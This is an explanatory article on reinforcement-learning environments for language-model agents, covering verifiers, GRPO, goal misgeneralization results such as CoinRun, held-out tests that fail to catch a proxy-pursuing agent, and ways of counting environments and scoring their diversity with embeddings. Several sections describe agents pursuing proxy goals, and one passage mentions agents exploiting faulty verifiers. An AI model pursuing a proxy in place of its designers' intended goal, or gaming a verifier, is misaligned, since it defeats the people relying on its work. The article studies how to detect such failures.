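# Measuring the diversity of reinforcement learning environments and the held-out generalization of language-model agents

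## Training environments, proxy goals and held-out tests

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools. It writes a command, a program runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write its next command. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times, a checker scores each attempt, and an update makes the better-scoring behavior more likely. An environment is a program that gives the agent tasks, states, actions and feedback under one set of rules, and might be a simulated online shop or a folder of broken code. A task is a single problem inside an environment, such as one customer's refund in the shop.

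Training sets can now hold hundreds or thousands of environments, and developers offer that variety as a reason to expect good behavior elsewhere. In *Agent World Model*, for example, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks, and report that agents trained on them generalize to unseen environments. A claim about competence (that the agent can cope with new tools and rules) is different from a claim about goals (that the agent does what its designers intended, and not something else that happened to score well). Evidence for either claim usually comes from a held-out test, which uses tasks or environments that the developers excluded from training. If the test shares a hidden pattern with the training set, the result can overstate what the agent learned.

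### One episode, from task to update

In an invented example modelled loosely on *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, a customer writes to a shop that she wants to return a grey kettle. The shop's database is the environment's state. The model cannot see it directly and has only the customer's message, the shop's rules and a list of tools. It writes a tool call asking for the customer's orders. The environment runs the query and returns an observation listing four orders, one of them for the kettle. The model then writes a second call that refunds one order, the database changes, and the model tells the customer that the refund is done.

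The next component is the verifier, the code or model that decides the reward for the attempt. In *τ-bench*, the verifier compares the final database with the single correct one and checks whether the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The database check matters because the agent's closing message is weak evidence that it completed the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that writes "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome to check is whether a reservation exists in the database.

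The model and the shop interact only through the harness. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) defines a harness as the program that builds the context for each model call, controls when calls occur, executes the tool requests and feeds the results back. In the kettle episode, the harness turned the model's text into a database query and put the four orders into the next prompt. Developers can replace the harness without changing the model's weights, so Anthropic treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the harness and model together.

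The shop came from a generator, a program or model that produces tasks or whole environments. In the pipeline that Wang and colleagues built, a language model starts from a short scenario, such as an online shop, and writes ten tasks for it. The model then designs a database that makes those tasks possible, writes the tools, and writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt. A language model also acts as judge, using that comparison and the record of the attempt to decide whether the attempt succeeded. If generated code fails to run, the pipeline returns the error message to the model for another try.

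A generator like this also keeps some features the same across environments. Every environment in *Agent World Model* keeps its state in the same kind of database, exposes its tools through one shared protocol and assumes that the user has already logged in. The generator described in *Envs-FORGE* (2026) converts all accepted environments to one common task format before training. These are sensible engineering choices, but they leave the training set with no variety in those features, however many environments it contains.

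Learning happens when the trainer compares several attempts at the same task. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to a paper called DeepSeekMath and then to the larger-scale training of DeepSeek-R1. The model attempts a task several times, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \delta}$$

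Here the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the model tries the kettle task four times and refunds the right order once, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) that the model wrote in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of those it wrote in the failures, in proportion to the advantage, as *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes. The update skips text returned by the tools. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) explains that this is because the model did not write that text, even though it influences the model's later actions.

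The trainer has one number per attempt and applies it to everything the model wrote. That number doesn't indicate why the attempt succeeded. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task doesn't affect the direction of learning.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines these parts formally. An environment consists of states, the actions open to the agent, the transitions that follow from those actions, possible observations, the interface that produces an observation from a state, and feedback such as rewards or test results. A task adds a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a verifier. Ten thousand more refund requests would give the shop more tasks without changing its rules. Zhang, Kong and colleagues argue that agents need practice under rules that really differ, because one fixed strategy then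 stops working and the agent has to infer the new rules by interacting with the environment. This is a position paper, so the claim is an argument rather than an experimental result.

### The argument from constant features

Suppose the shop's generator always puts the order in question at the top of the list. This could easily happen if the program creates the record a task needs and then fills the table with others. At least two policies (rules for choosing actions) would then solve every training task: one finds and refunds the order that matches the customer's description, and the other refunds whichever order is in the first row. Both leave the same database behind and earn the same reward, so the advantage formula doesn't favor either. Adding a thousand more shops doesn't help if the relevant order comes first in all of them.

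If the generator shuffles the rows and the kettle lands in third place, an attempt that matches the description earns 1, an attempt that refunds the first row earns 0, and the update favors matching the description. The main argument for variety is that when a feature varies independently of the goal, following the feature no longer earns the same reward as pursuing the goal. But if the model already refunds the first row in all four attempts, all four fail, the advantages are all zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The trainer can reinforce the intended behavior only if it appears in at least some attempts.

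Refunding the first row is an example of proxy behavior, which is behavior that earned reward in training but departs from the intended goal in some other situations. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a situation "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such situations gives no signal against pursuing the proxy goal optimally.

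Proxy behavior differs from incompetence because the agent still operates the tools well. It also differs from exploiting a faulty verifier, where the agent does something undesirable and scores highly. The first-row agent scores badly under a correct verifier once someone shuffles the rows.

### Procgen and the coin

The argument predates language-model agents, and its best-known evidence comes from video games. Many early benchmarks repeatedly put agents in near-identical situations, so it was unclear whether an agent had learned a skill or memorized a route. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games from OpenAI in which code builds each level from a random seed. OpenAI's announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), includes the heading "Environment diversity is key". The researchers trained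 agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels they had left out. Agents overfit small sets in almost every game, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. When trained on a fixed sequence of levels, agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but tests with a random sequence showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

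One of the 16 games, CoinRun, came from an earlier paper, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for getting past obstacles to reach a coin. The levels differ widely, but the coin is always at the far right, including in held-out levels from the same generator.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin at random reachable spots. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, so "move right" describes the behavior better than "go to the wall". Procgen's varied levels had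 made the agents competent, but the coin's position did not vary, so training did not distinguish getting the coin from moving right. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably.

The 2% figure is not a general rule. In a maze game from the same paper, the agent had to find cheese that at first always lay in the top right corner during training. The researchers gradually widened the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

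Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related limit. If the share of training situations that distinguish the goal from the proxy is no larger than the gap between the training score and the best possible score, some policy within that gap pursues the proxy. In the shop example, if the generator shuffles 2% of tasks and each list has four orders, the right order still lands first in a quarter of the shuffled lists. The first-row policy therefore fails in only 1.5% of tasks and earns an average reward of 0.985, so a training run that ends within two percentage points of a perfect score could end with this policy. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training will find it, and in the CoinRun result a small share of varied levels helped a lot.

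### What variety leaves open

Shuffling the rows removes only one shortcut. Every refund in the training set might also be for the full price, or every customer might be telling the truth. Each such constant allows two policies, one that relies on it and one that doesn't, to earn the same reward in training. Designers may not think of the constant as a feature.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which short training episodes kept one condition almost constant. Agents collected apples in a small grid world and could pick up shields against monsters. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was nearly always useful. In 200-step tests, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without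 monsters, did not have this problem.

The same paper describes a case that involves a language model but no reinforcement learning. The researchers prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with ten example dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each example contained exactly two unknown variables, so the model always had to ask the user a question before answering. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known.

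When two policies earn the same reward, which one a model learns depends mostly on its prior, meaning the tendencies it has from its architecture and earlier training, plus some chance. These tendencies are hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, matching color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied over 100 training pipelines using mazes with differently drawn objects and found the opposite: shape usually guided the agents more than color. They also trained agents on one goal and then another, and found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that played no part in the second goal.

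These are toy mazes, and it is uncertain how far the findings carry over to language models. A language model has already had a great deal of training before reinforcement learning begins, which could help or hinder it in learning the intended goal. A model that has read millions of sentences about returning things will probably look for the kettle and ignore the row order. Its earlier training may help less where the intended goal is unusual or the shortcut looks like normal practice. Good behavior after training on a varied set could therefore owe more to the earlier training than to the variety, and we can't tell which from the final score alone.

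### A held-out test that passes the wrong agent

A held-in score comes from tasks or environments used in training, and a held-out score comes from ones that were not. A held-out score means little unless readers know what the developers kept separate from training, because the degree of separation varies. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes 500 generated websites, with 350 for training, 75 for validation and 75 for the final test. The test sites share no page templates or task constraints with the training sites, although the same pipeline generated all 500.

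Consider how the two shop agents would do on three tests, assuming that both operate the tools without error and that each customer has four orders:

| Test | Agent that matches the description | Agent that refunds the first row |
|---|---:|---:|
| New customers in the training shops, relevant order first | 100% | 100% |
| New shops from the same generator, relevant order first | 100% | 100% |
| New shops, orders in random sequence | 100% | 25% |

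A full score on the second test would be no evidence that the agent refunds what the customer asked for, because the test repeats the coincidence that let the wrong policy earn reward in training. It would be decent evidence that the agent can handle unfamiliar shops, since the shops are new, and the products, tool names and refund rules may be too. That novelty could make the test look demanding in a write-up. Adding more shops of the same sort would make the score more precise, but it would still be misleading.

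Even the third test needs a baseline, since an agent that ignores the customer's description still gets one refund in four right. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels where the coin could be elsewhere. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's score is not much evidence that it learned to seek the coin. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come just from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

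## Deciding what counts as a different environment

The comparison above included a test on "new shops from the same generator", and people could reasonably disagree about whether those shops are new environments. A developer who counts shops could report thousands of environments, while another who counts sets of rules might report only one for the same training data. Readers therefore can't learn much from a claim about variety unless they know what the developer counted.

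### Attempts, tasks and rules

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways to enlarge a training set. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with its observations, actions and feedback, and trajectory scaling adds more attempts at much the same tasks. Task scaling adds goals, constraints or starting conditions while the rules stay the same. Environment scaling adds new rules. In the kettle shop, sixteen attempts at the kettle refund are sixteen trajectories, and a request to return a toaster is another task. A shop where the refund tool works only after a manager approves the refund is another environment, because the same call now has a different effect.

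In their notation, $E$ is an environment, $x$ is a task and $\tau$ is an attempt. Trajectory scaling widens the distribution $p(\tau \mid E, x)$ of attempts, task scaling widens $p(x \mid E)$, and environment scaling widens $p(E)$.

The number of trajectories grows fastest. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes training with 1,568 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each prompt, which makes about 25,000 trajectories per step. Those trajectories cover at most 1,568 different tasks, and counting them doesn't measure how many different sets of rules the tasks use.

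Counting rules has its own difficulty, since a change in an environment's code doesn't always change anything for the agent. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare environments by what an agent would see in them. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ runs for $H$ steps in environment $E$ and then in $E'$, and that $z_t$ is the observation, action and feedback at step $t$. The distance between the two is

$$d_{\text{beh}}(E, E'; H, \Pi) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

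Here $D$ measures the gap between two probability distributions, $\Pi$ is a set of policies used as probes, and "sup" takes the largest gap over those policies. If a shop switches to a different database and every tool still returns the same text, the distance is zero. But a zero holds only for the chosen probes and number of steps. If one of two shops blocks an account after its tenth refund, probes that run for five steps will not detect the difference.

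### Borderline cases

A new database under the same tools is probably the most common borderline case. Zhang and colleagues split a programmed environment into a rule scaffold and its content, such as page text and named entities. A new database changes the content, so it adds tasks but leaves the rules alone. Read literally, though, the distance formula counts two shops with different databases as different environments, because a probe can detect that the first query returns different orders in each. One way to settle the question is to load the same records into both shops and run the same calls; if the results match, the rules are the same.

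A renamed tool is harder to classify. The list of actions is part of the environment, and a call to `refund_order` fails in a shop that names the tool `issue_refund`, so the formula treats the two shops as different. But swapping the old names for the new ones would make the shops identical. Zhang and colleagues ask for "meaningfully different" rules, and a rename hardly qualifies. It seems best to count the renamed version as a variant of the same environment but record the change, because a language model reads tool names and may come to depend on them.

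A policy such as "no refunds after 30 days" could be part of the task or part of the environment. If the policy appears only in the agent's instructions and the refund tool still works on day 40, it is a constraint on the task. If the tool's code rejects the late refund, the transitions are different and so is the environment. A short description of the shop might be the same in both cases.

Researchers disagree about whether changing the verifier creates a different environment. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of over 2,000 papers on reinforcement learning environments, defines an environment by its states, actions and transitions, and assigns the reward to the task. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes the reward in the environment. Zhang and colleagues put a verifier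 in the task and a feedback channel in the environment. Two shops that are identical except that one rewards correct refunds and the other rewards fast refunds are one environment under Luo and colleagues' definition and two under Li and colleagues'. Whichever definition they use, researchers studying proxy behavior need to know that the rewards differ, because the reward determines which behavior training reinforces.

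The definition can also change how a whole system is classified. InfiniteWeb generates websites for training agents, and its developers describe it as environment synthesis. Li and colleagues list it among methods that build environments from scratch, but Zhang and colleagues classify it as task scaling. They count an environment as new only if it is reusable and has new rules, and a method doesn't meet that standard if its checks cover only the page elements and paths that particular tasks need. The two papers may agree on what InfiniteWeb produces, but only Li and colleagues would count its websites as environments.

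### What the large numbers count

Developers report their headline numbers in several units. The table below includes DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from China, Xiaomi's report, and the *Agent World Model* set that Wang and colleagues generated. The figures for SWE-Gym (a set of software repair tasks) and AgentScaler (a generator of tool-use environments) come from the survey by Li and colleagues.

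| Training set | Number | What one unit is |
|---|---:|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 1,827 environments | A generated database with its own tools |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 85,000 prompts | One task, usually with real tools |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | "thousands of environments" | A workspace of files with software tools |
| *Agent World Model* | 35,062 tools | One callable function in one of 1,000 environments |
| SWE-Gym | 11 repositories | One Python project from GitHub |
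| AgentScaler | 30,000 APIs | One callable service from an existing dataset |

DeepSeek's introduction mentions "over 1,800 distinct environments and 85,000 complex prompts", but most of the prompts don't use those environments. The report later lists 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 coding tasks, 5,908 code interpreter tasks and 4,417 "general agent" tasks. Only the general agent tasks, about 5% of the total, use the 1,827 generated environments. That is an average of 2.4 tasks per environment, compared with about 47 if all the prompts were spread across them. Search tasks make up 59% of the total, and the agent does them with real web search tools, so the 85,000 is mostly a count of the questions DeepSeek prepared.

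To make a general environment, an agent starts from a category such as planning a trip, collects data into a database and writes a set of tools. It then writes a simple task with a solution and a verifier, confirms that the solution passes, and makes the task harder in rounds, adding tools as needed. DeepSeek kept only the cases that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The count of 1,827 environments therefore depends partly on the model. A stronger one would probably have solved more cases, so the count would have been higher.

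DeepSeek's report includes one of these environments, a trip planner with fifteen tools. Fourteen look something up and the other submits the answer, so no tool changes the travel data, whereas a refund in the kettle shop changes the database. If most of the 1,827 environments work this way, they differ much more in content than in rules, but one example isn't enough to show that they do. DeepSeek also tested models on a sample of 50 general tasks. Its earlier model solved 12%, and the best closed model solved 62%. These results are good evidence that the tasks are hard, but they don't measure how varied the tasks are.

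The same report also uses "environment" in a second way. For the coding tasks, DeepSeek took bug reports and their fixes from GitHub and built "tens of thousands" of environments, one for each pair. If each of the 24,667 coding tasks counted as an environment, the headline figure would rise more than fourteenfold, to about 26,500, with no change in the training data.

Xiaomi's "thousands of environments" are workspaces for professional tasks. A planning agent designs the folders, selects software tools and plans the contents, and other agents write the files and fill the databases. Many of the tools are local imitations of real software. Two workspaces could use the same imitation program with different files, so the content would be new but the program would work the same way. The same language model also grades the open-ended parts of the work across all the workspaces. The count shows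 that Xiaomi has a large stock of separate starting points that it can reset and reuse, but not how many different programs the agent learned to operate.

Xiaomi uses "environment" for a single case in its cybersecurity tasks, much as DeepSeek does for coding. In each case, the agent has to write an input that triggers a known bug in a software project. Xiaomi rebuilds the project as it stood when the bug was reported, gives the agent the source code and a compiled program to run, and calls these "the complete runtime environment". The bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, which supplies tens of thousands of instances, so counting each case as an environment could give a far larger number than counting workspaces. All the cases have the same kind of verifier, which accepts an input if the crash matches the reported type and location.

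Tool counts can overstate diversity by counting the same function many times. The 1,000 environments in *Agent World Model* have about 35 tools each, and if 200 of them are shops, the total may include 200 functions that list a customer's orders. The total is best read as an upper limit on the number of different functions. AgentScaler's 30,000 APIs come from existing datasets, so they are less likely to all follow one template, but two weather services would still be counted separately.

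Containers are probably the least informative unit to count. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run. According to Li and colleagues, SWE-smith, another set of software repair tasks, shares one container image across thousands of tasks from the same repository. If a developer gave each of those tasks its own image, there would be thousands of images, but the agent would practice the same repairs. The number of repositories is more informative. SWE-Gym's tasks come from only 11 repositories, so a test on a twelfth would involve unfamiliar code.

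Surveys can list counts of different things under one heading. The "Size" column in Li and colleagues' survey gives 369 for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and 715,142 for AitW, a dataset of human demonstrations on Android phones. Because the first number counts tasks and the second counts demonstrations, the roughly 2,000-fold gap between them doesn't measure a difference in variety.

### A record sheet for each environment

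A developer can avoid most of these disputes by publishing a short record for every environment, so that readers can recount the set with whichever unit they prefer. Current surveys cover part of what such a record needs. Li and colleagues classify environments by eight attributes:

- whether code or a neural network runs the environment
- whether the agent can react to feedback
- whether it interacts live or learns from recordings
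- how much of the state it can see
- whether outcomes involve chance
- whether actions are discrete or continuous
- whether observations combine text, images or video
- whether there are several agents

These attributes are useful for telling a robot simulator from a text game, but they separate similar environments poorly. All 46 graphical-interface and research environments in the survey's tables are partially observable and have a single agent. For generated environments, the tables also list the source data and the model that wrote the environment. No table has a column for the harness, the authors or the type of verifier, though training and test environments can share structure through any of these without anyone noticing. Luo and colleagues do include the form of the reward among their seven dimensions.

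Code length is easy to report but doesn't help much in telling environments apart. Zhang and colleagues list two generators whose environments are similar in length but differ in other ways. EnvScaler produces text environments that average 863 lines of Python, with about 19 actions and pass-or-fail rewards. AutoEnv produces text, 2D and 3D environments that average 973 lines, with about six actions and some rewards that give partial credit. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating line counts as a measure of complexity.

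The sheet below has ten fields, with entries for an invented retail service desk.

| Field | What to write down | Retail desk |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The setting and the kind of work | Customer service for a shop |
| Rules | What each action does and what the code refuses; written policies separately | Changes or cancels any existing order; policy text limits cancellations to 30 days |
| State | What persists between actions, and in what form | Customers and orders in a database |
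| Tools | Names, inputs and effects | Find customer, list orders, change order, cancel order |
| Observation format | What the agent receives after an action | Database records as JSON |
| Verifier type | What it inspects and how it decides | Compares the final database with the correct one |
| Harness | Name, version and tool-call format | Shared harness, JSON tool calls |
| Generator | Program or model, with version | Service-desk generator |
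| Authors | Whoever wrote the templates, rules and checks | The generator's team |
| Source data | Where the content and tasks came from | Invented customer records |

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) provides ready-made categories for the domain and state fields. It sorts domains into physical, digital, social and abstract, and states into natural language, structured data and executable code. An environment can need two domain labels. The retail desk, for example, is digital because the agent works in a database, and social because the agent deals with a customer.

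Some entries will be unknown, especially for environments that a developer bought or collected from public sources, and it is better to mark them "unknown" than to leave them blank. The harness belongs on the sheet even though a new harness doesn't make a new environment. Xiaomi also treats harness variety as a dimension of training separate from variety in tasks and environments.

### The example set

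The worked calculations from here on use eight invented environments, with details chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Four are service desks for a retailer, an airline, a bank and a library. One generator produced all four and gave each a database and a verifier that checks the database at the end. The other four are a web shop, a bug repair task, a terminal repair task and a grid puzzle, which separate teams built with no shared code. All eight run in one harness, and the agent always acts by writing a tool call in JSON.

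| Environment | State | Tools | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail desk | Customers and orders | Find customer, list orders, change order, cancel order | Final database |
| Airline desk | Passengers and bookings | Find passenger, list bookings, change booking, cancel booking | Final database |
| Bank desk | Clients, balances and payments | Find client, list payments, change payment, cancel payment | Final database |
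| Library desk | Members and loans | Find member, list loans, change loan, cancel loan | Final database |
| Web shop | Current page and basket | Search, click | Purchased item against the request |
| Bug repair | Files of a Python project | Read file, edit file, run tests | Hidden tests |
| Terminal repair | Files and settings of a broken server | Run command | Script that inspects the server |
| Grid puzzle | Positions on a small board | Move | Piece on the goal square |

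The eight environments look alike on most of the attributes in Li and colleagues' survey: code runs them, the agent reacts to feedback, and it works alone with text. The code for the retail, airline and library service desks behaves identically apart from names and records, even though booking a flight and borrowing a book look like different tasks. The bank desk has one extra rule, which blocks raising a payment above the client's balance.

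Suppose each of the eight environments has 100 tasks and the trainer runs 16 attempts at each task. A developer could then truthfully report 12,800 trajectories, 800 tasks, 23 tools, eight environments or six sets of rules. The set also has five authoring pipelines (the people, models, templates and checks used to produce a family of environments) and one harness.

The choice of unit also affects what a held-out test appears to show. If the developer trains on the other seven environments and tests on the library desk, the test environment is new by the count of eight but not by the count of six, because the agent has already practiced the library's rules at the retail and airline desks.

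## Scoring the spread of a set with embeddings

The counts of eight and six for the same environments came from different rules about what makes two environments different. An embedding score doesn't need such a rule, but it depends on which text the developer chooses to embed. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model (the encoder) computes for a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A developer can compute one for each environment, treat the lists as points in space and measure how widely the points spread. In the example set, the choice of text moves the score from the highest possible value to the lowest.

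### From a text to a score

The developer first chooses a text to represent each environment. A task description is short and nearly always available, but it leaves out most of the rules. The code contains the rules and often the verifier, along with a lot of boilerplate. A trajectory records how the environment responded to an agent, so it comes closest to the behavior that Zhang and colleagues' distance formula compares. However, it also depends on the agent that produced it.

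The choice of encoder also affects the score. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compares four encoders on the same Wikipedia sentences. One represents writing style, and scores computed from it did not reflect differences in topic. The other three represent meaning, but they also gave different results. With MiniLM, the average distance between sentences responded weakly to both the number of topics and how evenly the sentences covered them. With Qwen3, it responded reasonably well to both. With E5, it responded strongly to evenness but weakly to the number of topics.

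Long texts are another difficulty. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, cut each text off after 256 tokens before embedding it. That may be reasonable for chat data, but environment code can run to hundreds of lines, so a developer using the same limit would compare little more than the opening of each file. Su and colleagues tested only single sentences, so their findings may not hold for whole programs.

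Once each environment has an embedding, the developer computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of every pair, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. The distance between the two environments is $1 - s_{ij}$. The developer then reduces the $n \times n$ table of similarities to one number, and Su and colleagues catalogue 21 ways of doing so. Papers sometimes use the same name for different formulas. For example, "Remote-Clique" is the sum of all the distances in one paper and their mean in another, so anyone who reports a score should print the formula.

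The simplest formula is the mean pairwise distance:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} (1 - s_{ij})$$

It is high when the environments are far apart on average.

The Vendi score comes from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*. Let $K$ be the table of similarities, with 1s on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. Then

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

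where $0 \log 0$ counts as 0. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to one, so they behave like the shares of different species in a habitat. Ecologists take the exponential of the entropy of those shares to get an "effective number" of species, and Friedman and Dieng apply the same idea to any collection with a similarity measure. A set with a Vendi score of 5 is as varied as five completely dissimilar items. The score runs from 1, when everything is identical, to $n$, when nothing has anything in common. It rewards having many dissimilar items in roughly equal proportions. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to the other "Hill numbers", a family of effective counts that differ in how much weight they give to rare items.

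The log-determinant uses the same table:

$$L = \log \det (K + \eta I)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\eta$ is a small positive constant. The determinant of $K$ is related to the volume the embeddings span, so the score is high when each environment adds a direction that the others lack.

Cluster coverage needs a reference collection as well as the set under test. The developer sorts the reference collection into $M$ clusters, assigns each environment to its nearest cluster, and computes

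$$C = \frac{\text{number of clusters with at least one environment}}{M}$$

This measure increases with each cluster the set reaches, even if only one environment falls in it. Yang and colleagues use a related measure, partition entropy, $-\sum_m p_m \log p_m$, where $p_m$ is the share of the set in cluster $m$. Partition entropy also increases when the set is spread more evenly across clusters. Both measures depend on the reference collection, so a set can score high by covering a narrow one.

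### Duplicates and set size

The Vendi score of a set of unrelated environments rises with the size of the set, but the mean pairwise distance does not. If every pair of environments is at distance 1, sets of 2, 8 and 1,000 environments all have a mean distance of 1, while their Vendi scores are 2, 8 and 1,000.

Friedman and Dieng make a related point about sets made up of equal-sized groups of identical items. In a large set, going from two groups to four raises the mean distance from 0.5 to 0.75, while going from 100 groups to 200 raises it only from 0.99 to 0.995. The Vendi score doubles in both cases. Mean distance is therefore a poor way to compare training sets that are already large.

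Duplicates affect the formulas differently. If the developer copies each of the eight environments once, the Vendi score stays at 8, because the formula in effect merges identical items and adds up their shares. The mean distance falls slightly, to 112/120, or 0.93. If the developer instead adds eight copies of one environment, that environment makes up nine sixteenths of the set. The Vendi score then falls to about 4.6 and the mean distance to 0.70, even though the set still contains all eight environments. This penalty is fair if the trainer samples environments in proportion to their number of copies, since the agent will then spend most of its practice in one environment, but not if the trainer samples each distinct environment equally often, since the copies then do no harm.

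Coverage ignores duplicates. The log-determinant is the most sensitive to them, since one exact copy makes the determinant of $K$ zero and its logarithm negative infinity. The constant $\eta$ prevents this, but the size of the penalty then depends on $\eta$.

Yang and colleagues show that mean distance can fail to reflect heavy repetition. They built training sets of 10,000 instructions and responses, including some with only 100 distinct examples. These repetitive sets had the same mean cosine distance, 0.634, as random samples of 10,000 from the full pool. If each of 100 examples appears 100 times, only about 1% of the pairs are identical, so the mean over all pairs hardly changes. On a combined scale of two chat benchmarks, where zero is average, models trained on the random samples scored 1.20 and models trained on the repetitive sets scored −1.35. The Vendi score, on the paper's scale,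 was about thirty times lower for the repetitive sets.

The encoder limits how high the Vendi score of a large set can go. With cosine similarity, the number of eigenvalues above zero can't be larger than the number of values in each embedding, so the score can't be either. MiniLM produces 384 values, so a developer with 1,827 completely unrelated environments would get a score of at most 384. Comparisons are safest between sets of the same size with the same encoder. If the sizes differ, a developer can draw samples from the larger set that match the size of the smaller one.

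### The example set under three representations

We can score the eight invented environments by hand if every similarity is either 0 or 1. Suppose the representation captures only the topic. The eight environments all have different topics, such as a retailer, an airline, a bank and a library, so the similarity between any two is 0. Each eigenvalue of $K/8$ is then 1/8, so the entropy is $\log 8$ and the Vendi score is 8.

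Now suppose the representation captures only which generator or team produced the environment. The four service desks become identical, because one generator wrote them all. They contribute one eigenvalue of 4/8, and the four separately built environments contribute 1/8 each. The entropy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \log 8 = \log 4$$

so the Vendi score is 4. There are five authoring pipelines, but one of them accounts for half the set, which brings the effective number down to 4. Of the 28 pairs of environments, six are pairs of service desks at distance 0, which gives a mean distance of 22/28, or 0.79.

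If the representation captures only the harness, all eight coincide, so the Vendi score is 1 and the mean distance is 0. The table also shows the log-determinant with $\eta = 0.1$ and the number of clusters the set occupies.

| What the representation captures | Vendi score | Mean distance | Log-determinant | Occupied clusters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Topic | 8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Generator | 4 | 0.79 | −5.1 | 5 |
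| Harness | 1 | 0.00 | −14.0 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same files, and no choice of formula would reconcile them. (The log-determinant is also hard to read by itself. With $\eta = 0.01$, the generator row would change from −5.1 to −12.4.)

Real encoders mix these features and give values between 0 and 1, but the choice of text still moves the result toward one of the rows. One-line descriptions would probably give a result close to the topic row. Code from a shared generator would make the service desks look alike. The agent's full prompts could give a result close to the harness row if the harness supplies most of the words.

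The choice also affects held-out tests. An embedding of descriptions could put the library desk far from the other seven environments. That distance would look like good evidence of separation, even though the library desk shares its rules with the retail and airline desks.

### Current practice

Developers mostly use embeddings to remove near-duplicates. For *Agent World Model*, Wang and colleagues started from 100 popular websites and had a language model propose more scenarios. They dropped any new scenario whose embedding was too similar to one already in the pool, using a cosine threshold of 0.85, and limited how many could come from common categories such as online shopping. The filter ran before the pipeline had written any databases, tools or checks, so two scenarios with different descriptions could pass it and later become shops with the same rules.

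*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the same limit for tasks, a cosine distance of 0.15, but compares environments by structure rather than with embeddings. *SynthTools* (2025) applies the method to individual tools. After removing exact copies, it embeds each tool's name and body and links any two tools whose similarity reaches a threshold, to form a graph of likely duplicates.

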